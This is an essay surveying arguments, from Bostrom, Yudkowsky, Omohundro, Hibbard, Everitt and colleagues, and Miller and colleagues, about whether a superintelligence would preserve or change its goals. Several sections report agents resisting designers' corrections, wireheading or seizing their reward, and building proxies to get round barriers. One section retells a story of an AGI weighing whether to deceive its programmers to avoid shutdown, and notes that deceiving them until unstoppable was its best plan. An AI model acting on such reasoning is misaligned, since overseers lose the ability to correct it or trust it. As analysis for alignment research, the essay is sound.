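# Would a Friendly Superintelligence Change Its Own Top-Level Goals?

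## The question and the ideas it rests on

Goal preservation is the problem of what a very capable AI system would do with the power to rewrite its own goals. Suppose a system plans medical research, runs hospitals and advises governments better than any person could, all because its top-level goal is for people to flourish. Its programmers have given it access to its own code so that it can repair faults and make itself faster, and one of the files it can edit specifies that goal. It could leave the file alone, or it could replace "people flourish" with "people live as long as possible", "all sentient beings flourish", or a goal that has nothing to do with people. Writers on AI have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether such a system would ever change its goal.

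Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a computer or in cultured brain tissue. It excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which was good only at chess, as well as companies and the scientific community, which are not integrated like a single mind. A friendly superintelligence is one whose top-level goal is the good of people, and perhaps of other sentient beings. Self-modification means a system changing its own code, parameters or design. A successor is either the modified system or a new system that the original builds.

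### Goals and the means to them

A machine can "want" something without necessarily feeling anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) starts with a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, steering the room towards 73. The thermostat has no picture of the room. A mind with goals, on his account, has one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and chooses actions it predicts will lead from the first to the second.

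A top-level goal, also called a terminal goal, final goal or supergoal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to achieve something else. Yudkowsky's example is a commuter who opens a car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and goes to work to make money. If the job disappears, the commuter no longer has a reason to open the door. Similarly, a chess player values a rook for what it contributes to winning, and gives it up without regret when the sacrifice wins the game.

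Instrumental goals therefore shift whenever beliefs shift. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns better, it will use water instead, but its top-level goal will still be a wet sponge. In the same way, a system that wants people to flourish might replace one medical programme with another, or stop running hospitals altogether, without changing what it ultimately wants. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily confuse a change in instrumental goals with a change in top-level goals.

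A utility function makes "wanting" precise. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's goals. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a traveller has a flight to catch and can leave home at the usual time or half an hour early. Catching the flight after a full night's sleep has a utility of 100 for her, catching it after a shortened night 95, and missing it 0. If she leaves at the usual time she has a 90 per cent chance of making the flight, and if she leaves early she has a 99 per cent chance:

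- Usual time: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90
- Early: 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 0 = 94.05

She leaves early. A man facing the same journey hardly cares about the trip and puts missing the flight at 80. Leaving at the usual time is worth 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 80 = 98 to him, and leaving early is worth 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 80 = 94.85, so he leaves at the usual time. The roads and the probabilities are the same for both. Changing an agent's utility function can therefore change what it does even when it has learned nothing new about the world.

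Now suppose the woman could take a pill that gave her the man's preferences. To decide whether to take it, she has to score the result, using either her numbers or his. According to the best-known argument for goal preservation, she would use her own, because those are the goals she has when she decides. Much of the later dispute is about whether that answer is as obvious as it looks.

The arithmetic is an idealisation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, argues that exactly maximising utility takes more computation than any physical system could carry out, so every real goal-directed thing is at best a "pseudo-agent", on a spectrum with the thermostat at its lower end. People are pseudo-agents too, and it is hard to say what a person's top-level goal is. Yudkowsky thought one could make a case for declared philosophy, for emotions, or for pleasure and pain, and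 he called the human goal system a "godawful mess". An argument about an agent with one clear utility function may or may not apply to an agent whose goals are such a mess.

### Four ways a goal can change

An agent's top-level goal can change in four ways, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

The agent may choose to change its goal. It considers a version of itself with a different goal, predicts what that version would do, and makes the edit. Building a successor with a different goal and handing it control amounts to the same decision.

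A goal may also change by accident. Yudkowsky mentions radiation that flips a single bit in memory, and an ordinary programming error. Either might produce an intelligence that the present system would regard as unfriendly. He expected a friendly AI to agree with its programmers that it needed safeguards against such accidents, because it would want to avoid them as much as they would. Goal drift is a change that nobody chose and that happens as a side effect of learning or of other changes. It can build up slowly, over many improvements that each looked harmless.

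Someone other than the system itself may change its goals. Programmers can retrain it, and a thief or a rival can tamper with it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and thought it perfectly possible that it would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal.

The remaining possibility is that the wording of the goal stays the same but the system's interpretation of it changes. A system with the goal that people should flourish might at first measure flourishing by health and income, and some years later give more weight to friendship, or to people's freedom to run their affairs without help from machines. In the comments on Yudkowsky's December 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader distinguished between a change in the utility function, the formula that encodes the goal, and a change in how that formula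 maps onto states of the world. The reader thought that a superintelligence would guard against both, because both would be bad according to its current goal as it currently interprets it.

That is less clear for the mapping than for the formula. Bostrom had suggested that designers need not always spell out a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant, or to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. A system built this way would fail at its task if it didn't revise its reading of the goal as it learned more.

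Whether a friendly superintelligence would change its goals is mainly a question about changes it chooses to make, since those are the only ones its own judgement decides. Accidental changes also matter, because a system that rewrites its planning or its memory puts its goal at some risk, and has to weigh that risk before it decides. Edits by other people matter because the agent can choose to allow or prevent them. With a goal as broad as human flourishing, it is often unclear whether a change is a better understanding of the goal or a different goal.

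### The question from 2001 to 2008

*Creating Friendly AI* was a near-book-length plan that Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and formally launched on 15 June 2001. In the design he proposed, friendliness is the AI's only top-level goal. Everything else the AI does, including improving itself, is valuable only if it leads to friendliness. Self-improvement is therefore worthwhile only if the AI stays friendly, since a more capable AI could then do more good.

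Yudkowsky warned that programmers might be tempted to make self-improvement a separate goal that outranks friendliness, so that a young AI would spend most of its effort on improving itself and little on helping the people within reach. He called this an incorrect hack. He said the programmers should ask themselves why they want the AI to improve, find that the reason is the later benefit to humanity, and give the AI that reason. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and put little trust in multiple barriers against an AI that had turned hostile.

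But the same work also suggests that a Friendly AI should be able to revise the idea of friendliness it was given. In a passage on what perfection would look like, Yudkowsky imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and an utterly different underlying philosophy. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would be clever enough to redesign itself along the lines of the later book, and would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers had got friendliness wrong. Further on, he wrote that real Friendly AIs also need the ability to choose between moralities, so that they can find the true philosophy of friendliness despite their makers' mistakes. In the passage on perfection, he deliberately set aside the possibility that sensitivity to philosophical argument might make the AI's morality more fragile. That risk is serious, because an AI that can reason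 its way out of a mistaken definition of friendliness might also reason its way out of a correct one.

Bostrom's paper followed in 2003, in a conference volume on decision making in humans and in artificial intelligence. He recommended friendliness as the top goal and cited Yudkowsky's work for the idea. He thought the choice of goal mattered so much because the first superintelligence might have no rival and could then thwart any attempt to stop it. A well-meaning team that made one big mistake could end up with the paperclip maker, or with what Bostrom called a false utopia, a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. If the team got the goal right, he thought, the system would not deliberately give it up, because it would judge each option by the goals it held at the time. This claim covers only changes the system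 chooses to make. By the same reasoning, a system with a bad goal would keep that goal too.

By December 2008 Yudkowsky was debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *What I Think, If Not Why* lists his positions in that debate without the arguments for them. He expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift along the way. Once it became skilled enough to guarantee the effects of its own changes, its values would never change again, whatever they had become. He hoped instead for an AI that never made any change to itself that might alter its values, with guarantees strong enough to hold through a billion successive self-modifications.

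In this second scenario, the plan for permanently stable values begins with an AI replacing itself. The post rules out writing the programmers' own moral views into the AI. Instead, an initial system would work out what humanity as a whole would settle on after reflection, then output new code that overwrites the system itself. It would do this because its makers gave it that goal. Yudkowsky called the proposal Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

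Readers disputed the claim that a friendly superintelligence's goals would be stable. One called it "blather" to suppose that a superintelligent machine would stay within limits set by humans, and another replied by quoting Bostrom's remark that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is no friend. A critic in the same thread complained that Bostrom had slipped from "friendly", which means well disposed, to "friend", which implies loyalty and affection between particular people. Somebody else doubted that anyone could give a system with access to its own internals a lasting goal about the outside world, since it might conclude that altering those internals was an easier way to satisfy itself. This problem is called wireheading, and people usually compare it to drug addiction. Another objection was that a mind far greater than ours would question its values at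 least as hard as people question theirs.

In the comments, a critic asked whether an AI that was free to abandon Yudkowsky's scheme would almost certainly do so eventually. The reply was that a person is free to cut off his own hand with an axe but is very unlikely ever to do it, because he has reasons not to and those reasons don't weaken over time. This seems right as a reply to the idea that freedom and time are enough to bring about a change. But it assumes that no new evidence or reasons turn up, and a superintelligence would presumably find many that no human has thought of.

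Would a friendly superintelligence change its own top-level goal? To do so with good reason, what would it have to foresee about the agent it would become, and about how that agent would treat the people it now wants to benefit?

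## The case that it would keep its goals

A friendly superintelligence would have good reason to change its goal only if it foresaw that people would do better under an agent that no longer cared about them, or that cared about them differently. Bostrom argued in a single paragraph in 2003 that it would hardly ever foresee this, and he called the point elementary.

### Bostrom's argument and the murder pill

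An agent choosing between options predicts the results of each and judges them by its current goals. Suppose its top-level goal is X, and one option is to turn itself into an agent that wants Y. The new agent would work toward Y. If the current agent expects this to set back X, it will judge the change a bad option and, if it is rational, reject it.

Suppose the system that runs hospitals because it wants people to flourish considers adopting the goal that people live as long as possible. It predicts that its successor would keep dying patients on machines against their wishes, forbid mountaineering, and close concert halls to pay for clinics. People would live longer, but many of them would live worse by the system's current goal, so it keeps that goal. It only needs to care about people and foresee what the successor would do to them to make this choice, even if it doesn't value consistency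 or have a rule against editing its goals.

An agent judges its options by its present goals almost by definition, because if it used some other standard, we would call that standard its goal. But the claim that losing a goal makes it less likely to be achieved is a forecast, which can be wrong in a particular case. Bostrom allows for this, since his agent refuses the change if it thinks that X will suffer, and he wrote only that changing one's top goal is "generally" irrational. Critics have also asked why the goals an agent is about to lose should determine whether it changes them.

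Bostrom applied the argument to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clearly identified top goal, and he took this as a good reason to build one that way. People have competing drives, desires, plans and ideals that shift with their condition, and may have no top goal at all. A man who wants to be a good father when he is rested, and to be left alone when he is tired, has no single goal by which to judge a drug that would make him more patient. The argument leaves open what a superintelligence with similarly competing motives would do.

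In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) responds to the claim that friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own code and break whatever constraints its makers had put there. He agrees that the AI would be able to do this, but argues that the ability would not give it a motive. As an analogy, he says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. He might be delighted with the results after taking it, but that gives him no reason to take it now, since his later delight is what would make him dangerous.

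The pill is an easy case because its effect is certain and is the opposite of what he wants, and hardly anyone has mixed feelings about murder. A pill that made him care slightly less about strangers and slightly more about his own family would be harder to refuse on the same grounds, and one with uncertain effects would be harder to judge. But the example shows that the reasoning can apply to people where their wishes are settled enough, even if they have no clear top goal.

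### How a system might come to have one clear goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the kind of goal structure that Bostrom's argument depends on. He called the tendencies he predicted "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, goes through the steps using the example of a chess-playing robot.

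A change to the robot's own software affects everything it does afterwards. It has a strong reason to improve itself, since a more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game. But a mistake that subtly altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so it also has a strong reason to study itself before changing anything. Its programmers may have left its goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions of the robot will modify themselves too, and if those changes are to serve the present goal, the robot should make that goal explicit now.

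Making a goal clear means settling conflicts. If the robot also wants to play checkers, it has to decide how much checkers is worth relative to chess. Here Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem, a result from the foundations of economics. On his reading, an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected utility of some utility function, or it can be exploited, losing resources without gaining anything it values. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and petrol without ever being better off than when she set out. Market competition and natural selection put an agent at a disadvantage for such an inconsistency only when some competitor is already exploiting it. A machine that examines its own structure could look for every such weakness in advance, and would have reason to remove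 those that don't take too many resources to fix.

Bostrom's argument applies once the goal is an explicit utility function. Omohundro wrote that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", meaning your current utility and not some other one. If an agent that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, it would work against what it had wanted. Omohundro allowed three unusual kinds of case in which a system would want to change its utility function.

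His account has a gap where the muddle of motives becomes a utility function. The traveller can repair her preferences by reversing any one of the three. Her favourite city becomes Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which she reverses, and she can't use her old preferences to choose because they are what needs repairing. A machine with muddled motives would be in the same position. Tidying them into one utility function is itself a change of goals, possibly a large one, and the reasons for protecting the function apply only afterwards. If friendliness starts out as one motive among several, it might not survive the tidying.

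### Counting paperclips

In a later online debate about goal stability, one participant put numbers on the argument. A machine wants only paperclips. It doesn't care about survival for its own sake, and plans to melt itself down for paperclips in the end. It is considering a new goal, storing energy, which it has so far valued only as a means of making paperclips. It simulates both futures up to the point where the galaxy's resources run out:

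- If it keeps its goal, there will be 10³² paperclips.
- If it adopts the new goal, there will be 10³⁰ paperclips and 10³⁰ megajoules of stored energy.

The AI's current utility function returns the number of paperclips, so the future in which it keeps this goal scores 10³² and the future in which it changes the goal scores 10³⁰. The megajoules in the second future add nothing to its score. Keeping the goal therefore scores a hundred times higher, even though the function has no term for keeping the goal.

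The opposing participant accepted the arithmetic but wasn't convinced, because the new function would give the change a high score. He argued that an agent that fully understood its own workings could compare many utility functions and adopt whichever one would give it the highest score. He thought humans don't do this because they can't inspect or edit themselves well enough and because one of their goals is never to change their goals, a goal that a machine might not have.

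The machine is trying to make paperclips and uses its score only to count them. The energy function is a piece of text that the machine is considering installing. Until the machine installs it, the function's output is just another fact about the world, and the machine has no reason to care about it unless it affects the supply of paperclips.

Scores from different functions can't be compared anyway. In the example, 10³⁰ megajoules is the same amount of energy as 10³⁶ joules. A machine that compared raw scores would keep its goal if the new function counted in megajoules but drop it if the function counted in joules, even though the two futures would be physically identical. A machine that wanted a high score from any function would also have no reason to choose one that measures energy, because it could install one that gives every outcome the highest score.

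The objection does hold for a machine with a different goal. "Make as many paperclips as possible" and "make the number returned by whatever function is stored here as large as possible" produce the same behaviour as long as the stored function counts paperclips and nobody can edit it. Once the machine can edit the function, only the second goal gives it a reason to do so. A programmer could easily write one goal while intending the other.

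### What the formal results prove

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed a theoretical machine, called a Gödel machine, that is built to follow this argument. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. A proof that the new code is equally good is not enough. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a new utility function must be provably "useful according to the present utility function". A Gödel machine could therefore change its goal only in the rare case where it could prove that the change served the goal it already had.

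Yudkowsky's own argument for proof drew on chip design. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it is made, so they verify it with machine-checked proofs. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He added that people can't reliably check such a proof by eye, and that the theorem provers of the time could not design and verify a whole chip unaided. A machine that waited for proof before changing itself would make few bad changes, but it might make few changes at all.

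Hibbard showed that an agent can keep its goals without having to prove anything. His agent acts in steps. After each history h, the record of its actions and observations so far, its policy π produces two things: the next action a′, and the policy π′ that it will use from then on. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The best policy, π*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* always picks itself as the next policy, so the agent never modifies itself.

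He proved it by contradiction. Suppose another policy had a higher value than π* after some history. Then it would still have a higher value after at least one possible next observation. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both policies and cancels out, so the other policy can have a higher value only by then picking a better pair of action and next policy. But π* picks the best pair by definition, so no such policy exists.

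The proposition assumes that γ stays constant, that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain. The assumption about reading matters because an agent whose rivals can see its goals may sometimes benefit from changing them. Because the formula uses the same u at every step, Hibbard also assumes that the agent judges its whole future by its present utility function. He proves that such an agent has nothing to gain from changing that function. The agent can still learn, since the framework already lets it improve its predictions by looking back over its history.

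What if an agent judges its future in some other way? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave their agents more power than any real machine would have. At every step, along with its ordinary action, the agent can install any utility function it likes, so long as the function gives each history a utility between 0 and 1. They defined three kinds of agent:

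- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function, and predicts what its modified self would really do.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. To see how the three agents differ, suppose that the agent expects 0.6 per step if it goes on trying to win, and that a version of it with no reason to win would earn 0.1 by the original function. Let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every future step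 adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agents then score their futures like this:

| Agent | Keeps the chess goal | Installs the function that always returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, installing the constant function at every step is an optimal policy. No function can return more than 1, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function is certain to reach it. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving a perfect score, and it could be hard to stop.

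An ignorant agent doesn't take its own modifications into account when it forecasts the future, so it gives a policy the same value whichever modification the policy makes. Because it is indifferent to being changed, it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports Bostrom. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has lower expected utility than keeping the original policy, and the agent doesn't install it. The same reasoning applies at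 each later step.

This result goes further than Proposition 4. Hibbard had shown that one of the best policies never modifies itself, but he needed the rule about strict gains to conclude that the agent would follow it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent also has a best policy that never modifies itself, but the agent might not follow it if policies that do modify themselves are equally good. Their theorem holds no matter how a realistic agent chooses among equally good policies. It covers only situations that the agent gets into, so a successor might be badly prepared for situations that its own choices keep it out of.

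They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by the original utility function, because these agents are defined as maximising it. The failures of the other two agents are the informative results.

More intelligence would not help a hedonistic agent keep its goal, and would probably let it find the bug sooner. Omohundro had predicted that advanced systems of any design would preserve their goals. The theorems support that prediction only for agents that foresee the consequences of modifying themselves and judge them by their present utility function. Everitt and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can produce agents with an incentive to modify themselves.

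Being realistic also has drawbacks. If the designers got the utility function wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to explore, trying unpromising actions now and then to learn, it may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. If they planned to improve its utility function gradually as it learned what people value, it will want to stop learning. Designers who wrote down a first guess at "flourishing" and intended to replace it later could find the system defending that guess. They would do better with a fixed goal that refers to whatever flourishing turns out to be, since the system could then learn more about flourishing without any change to the function.

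### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported experiments on rats with wires connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats neglected food to keep activating the wires. A machine that wireheads similarly manipulates its own measure of success. Omohundro's chess robot has a register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize that number, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small sub-program can increase the number directly.

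In 2008, a reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* doubted that a superintelligence could have a lasting goal about the outside world, disputing Bostrom's claim that the point is elementary. The reader conceded that designers might isolate the part of the system that holds the goal, but argued that a superintelligence would then look for ways around the barrier.

Omohundro also doubted that such barriers would work. If designers gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, he said, it might build a proxy agent to run the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and modify that. A barrier helps only if the system's goals give it no reason to get past it, so any protection against wireheading has to come from those goals.

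Part of that protection follows from the theorem about realistic agents. A realistic chess agent that found the bug would not use it, because its successor would win fewer games. Similarly, a system that wants people to flourish would gain nothing from adopting a utility function that gives the maximum score while people starve. Omohundro (2008) expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption.

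But an agent can also leave its utility function alone and corrupt the inputs to it. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this, and they note that their theorem does not rule out an agent that reprograms the chessboard to report wins it never had. If the utility function is simply the reward received, a realistic agent will preserve that function and seize control of the reward. Its designers believed its goal was to win at chess, but its goal was reward all along.

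Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this danger with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In Hibbard's account of their argument, an agent trained by reward gets a reward of 1 at every step if it uses the box, and less than 1 on average if it doesn't. At first the agent isn't sure the box exists. If it gives that a probability of p, using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most r·p + (1 − p), where r is the average reward for not using the box when it exists. If r is 0.6, the agent prefers the box once p is above about 0.71, and it can push p close to 1 by exploring.

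Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. They were out of sight when he wrote the paper, and he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they were doing. He gave the same motive to agents in two small simulated worlds. In one, a variable that the agent can observe keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it switches on the delusion box, it can't see the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

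Hibbard gave these two as examples and did not claim to have proved the result for a broad class of agents. He also noted that an agent in a fully predictable world would no longer need to observe that world once it had learned how it works. The larger difficulty is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they must describe what they care about in terms that will later match something in the model. For example, one of Hibbard's functions returns 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy, so the agent has to identify both John Smith and his health in its model. Human flourishing would be much harder to identify.

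So the 2008 objection still has some force. If a system's goal really is about people, the formal results show that it has good reason not to change that goal, and Hibbard's examples suggest that it would want an accurate view of how people are doing. But the results don't show how to give a system such a goal. Omohundro said that the problem disappears if designers define the utility function in terms of what they want to happen in the world, but the reader doubted that anyone could do that.

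### What the argument assumes

The argument that a friendly superintelligence would keep its top-level goal needs all of the following assumptions:

- **It has a definite top-level goal.** If it has a muddle of motives, there may be no single standard by which to reject a change, and making the motives consistent could itself change what it wants.
- **It judges the future by its present goal.** A system that wants a high score from whatever utility function it will have later has a reason to install an easier one.
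- **It foresees how a modification would change its behaviour.** Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents knew which actions would modify them and how, and said that later work should relax this. A real system would have to find out.
- **Its goal is about the world.** A system whose goal is a reward signal or a number in a register can keep that goal and still neglect people entirely.
- **Nobody else changes the goal, and no accident does.** Hibbard warned that an agent may make a mistake, or may fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.
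- **The change would make the present goal less likely to be achieved.** This is usually true, because an agent that wants something tends to bring about more of it than an agent that doesn't. Where it is false, the same reasoning tells the system to change its goal.

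## Cases in which changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom, the main defenders of goal preservation, both list cases in which an agent would serve its present goal better by changing it. Omohundro described three in his 2008 talk and called them "odd cases". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists four: a goal may take a lot of resources to store, the agent may have preferences about its own goals, other agents may have preferences about the agent's goals, and other agents may be able to see those goals.

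Omohundro traced his cases to the fact that a utility function is physically stored. It takes up memory, and others may be able to read it, so it can help or hinder the goal independently of the choices it guides.

### Storage costs and goals about goals

Suppose a friendly system's utility function includes a very long set of provisions for weighing the interests of settlers on Titan. Storing and processing them lowers the system's utility by 0.01 units. The chance that anyone will ever settle there is one in a million, and if anyone did, not having the provisions would lower its utility by 1,000 units. The expected loss from deleting them is 0.001 units, a tenth of the loss from keeping them, so the system deletes them. Omohundro thought such cases unlikely. They also matter little, because an agent deletes only provisions it expects almost never to use.

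An agent may also have a goal about its own goals. Omohundro imagined a utility function that measures how long the agent's stored utility function will be zero. The agent can best maximise this function by replacing it with one that is always zero. He thought that nobody would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a less contrived example, in which an agent's final goal might be to become an agent motivated by compassion. He compares this to people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly like children, but they predict that they will come to value their own child for its own sake. Some may want to become people who care about someone else in that way, while others may want the experience of being a parent and accept that it will change their goals.

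A friendly system would have a goal that can be served by changing it only if its designers gave it such a goal or it acquired one by accident. If its designers told it to become whatever kind of agent people would on reflection want it to be, it might rewrite much of its utility function, and every change would serve its original goal.

### Goals that others can see

Other agents' preferences about a system's goals can also give it a reason to change them. A donor might offer to pay for a hundred clinics on condition that the system running them comes to value opera for its own sake. If the system could do this with little harm to patients, the change would serve its goal of helping people. Bostrom notes that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate someone's preference.

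More often, others want to know an agent's goals so that they can predict what it will do. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its side of a bargain will miss bargains that would have helped it. Bostrom suggests that it might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it has. Omohundro describes a more hostile version, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which the agent adds a preference for retribution to its utility function and then reveals the new function. The preference is strong enough that the agent would punish an attacker even if doing so harmed the agent itself. If potential attackers believe this, they may leave the agent alone, in which case it never has to carry out the punishment.

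Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) base their argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* on cases of this kind. They begin with a story about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants only to make paperclips. It raises its own intelligence to roughly the human level so that it can make more. Its programmers find out and worry that it may one day turn them into paperclips. But they also expect it to bring them fame and fortune, so before deciding whether to turn it off, they ask what it can do to calm their fears.

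The AGI considers promising to look after its programmers. But it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and the programmers would probably realise this. It also considers pretending to change its goal, but judges the risk of getting caught too high. So it really does change its utility function, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity, because people it doesn't yet care about might also turn it off. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

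Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour for achieving a goal sometimes includes changing the goal. They are answering the objection that if behaving differently would produce more paperclips, an AGI could behave that way and keep its goal. They imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, who threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts the utility function he chooses. The agent could not satisfy him by changing only its behaviour, because he could see that its utility function was the same.

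They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

- It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think meeting the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but expect it to be met only where the other two hold as well. An AGI could meet the third by showing its code, or by letting a program inspect the code and reveal only the utility function. Its actions would also reveal much about its goals.

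The story depends on the programmers being good at detecting a faked goal change. The plan that best served the AGI's original goal was to keep that goal and deceive everyone until nobody could stop it. If the AGI had been better at lying, or the programmers worse at detecting it, the same reasoning would have led it to follow that plan.

### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak thesis, that almost any such combination is possible in at least one environment, from a strong thesis, that almost any combination is possible in every environment. Their cases count only against the strong thesis. For example, if people are monitoring an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and can switch it off, a highly intelligent AI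 might not keep that goal, while a less intelligent one might never see why it should change.

This does little to weaken Bostrom's claim, which was only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. He also allowed that a mind able to modify itself might not stay as it was. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Miller and colleagues write that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI. In their cases, the machine uses its intelligence to recognize that others are watching and predict how they will respond, not to conclude that paperclips are a silly thing to want.

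Their most extreme case is a world in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. Any AGI that falls slightly behind dies, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by making itself a more reliable ally. If a higher p always brings in more resources, each AGI has to match its rivals, and p approaches 1. A friendly system would end up giving people very little weight, even though each change would have served the goal it had before, because it can't help people if it dies. If the AGIs could agree on a cap for p, they could all keep much more of their original goals.

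A series of goal changes can end badly even if each one looks good at the time. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and both agree to give half weight to each product so that they can trust each other. Then they meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. Under their shared function, war scores 10 and giving in scores 15, so they give in. Under the paperclip maker's original function, war scores 10 and giving in scores 0. The paperclip maker had good reasons for both changes, but it now works against its original goal.

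Miller and colleagues propose that, as a safeguard, the paperclip maker include in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by the original goal. But the thumbtack maker would then have to accept an ally that still defers to its original goal on some questions, and would be even more suspicious of anything that made the ally's new fondness for thumbtacks easy to erase.

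### The father and the robber

Philosophers and economists applied this reasoning to people long before anyone applied it to machines. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one.

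If the owner opens the safe, the robber may take the gold and then kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious. The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to continue. Threats no longer work, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who seems too irrational to write down the car's number plate.

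The father wants his children to live, and for those few minutes he serves that goal best by being unable to act on it sensibly. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He accepts that the drugged father might hurt himself or the children, but the father has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber will kill them all.

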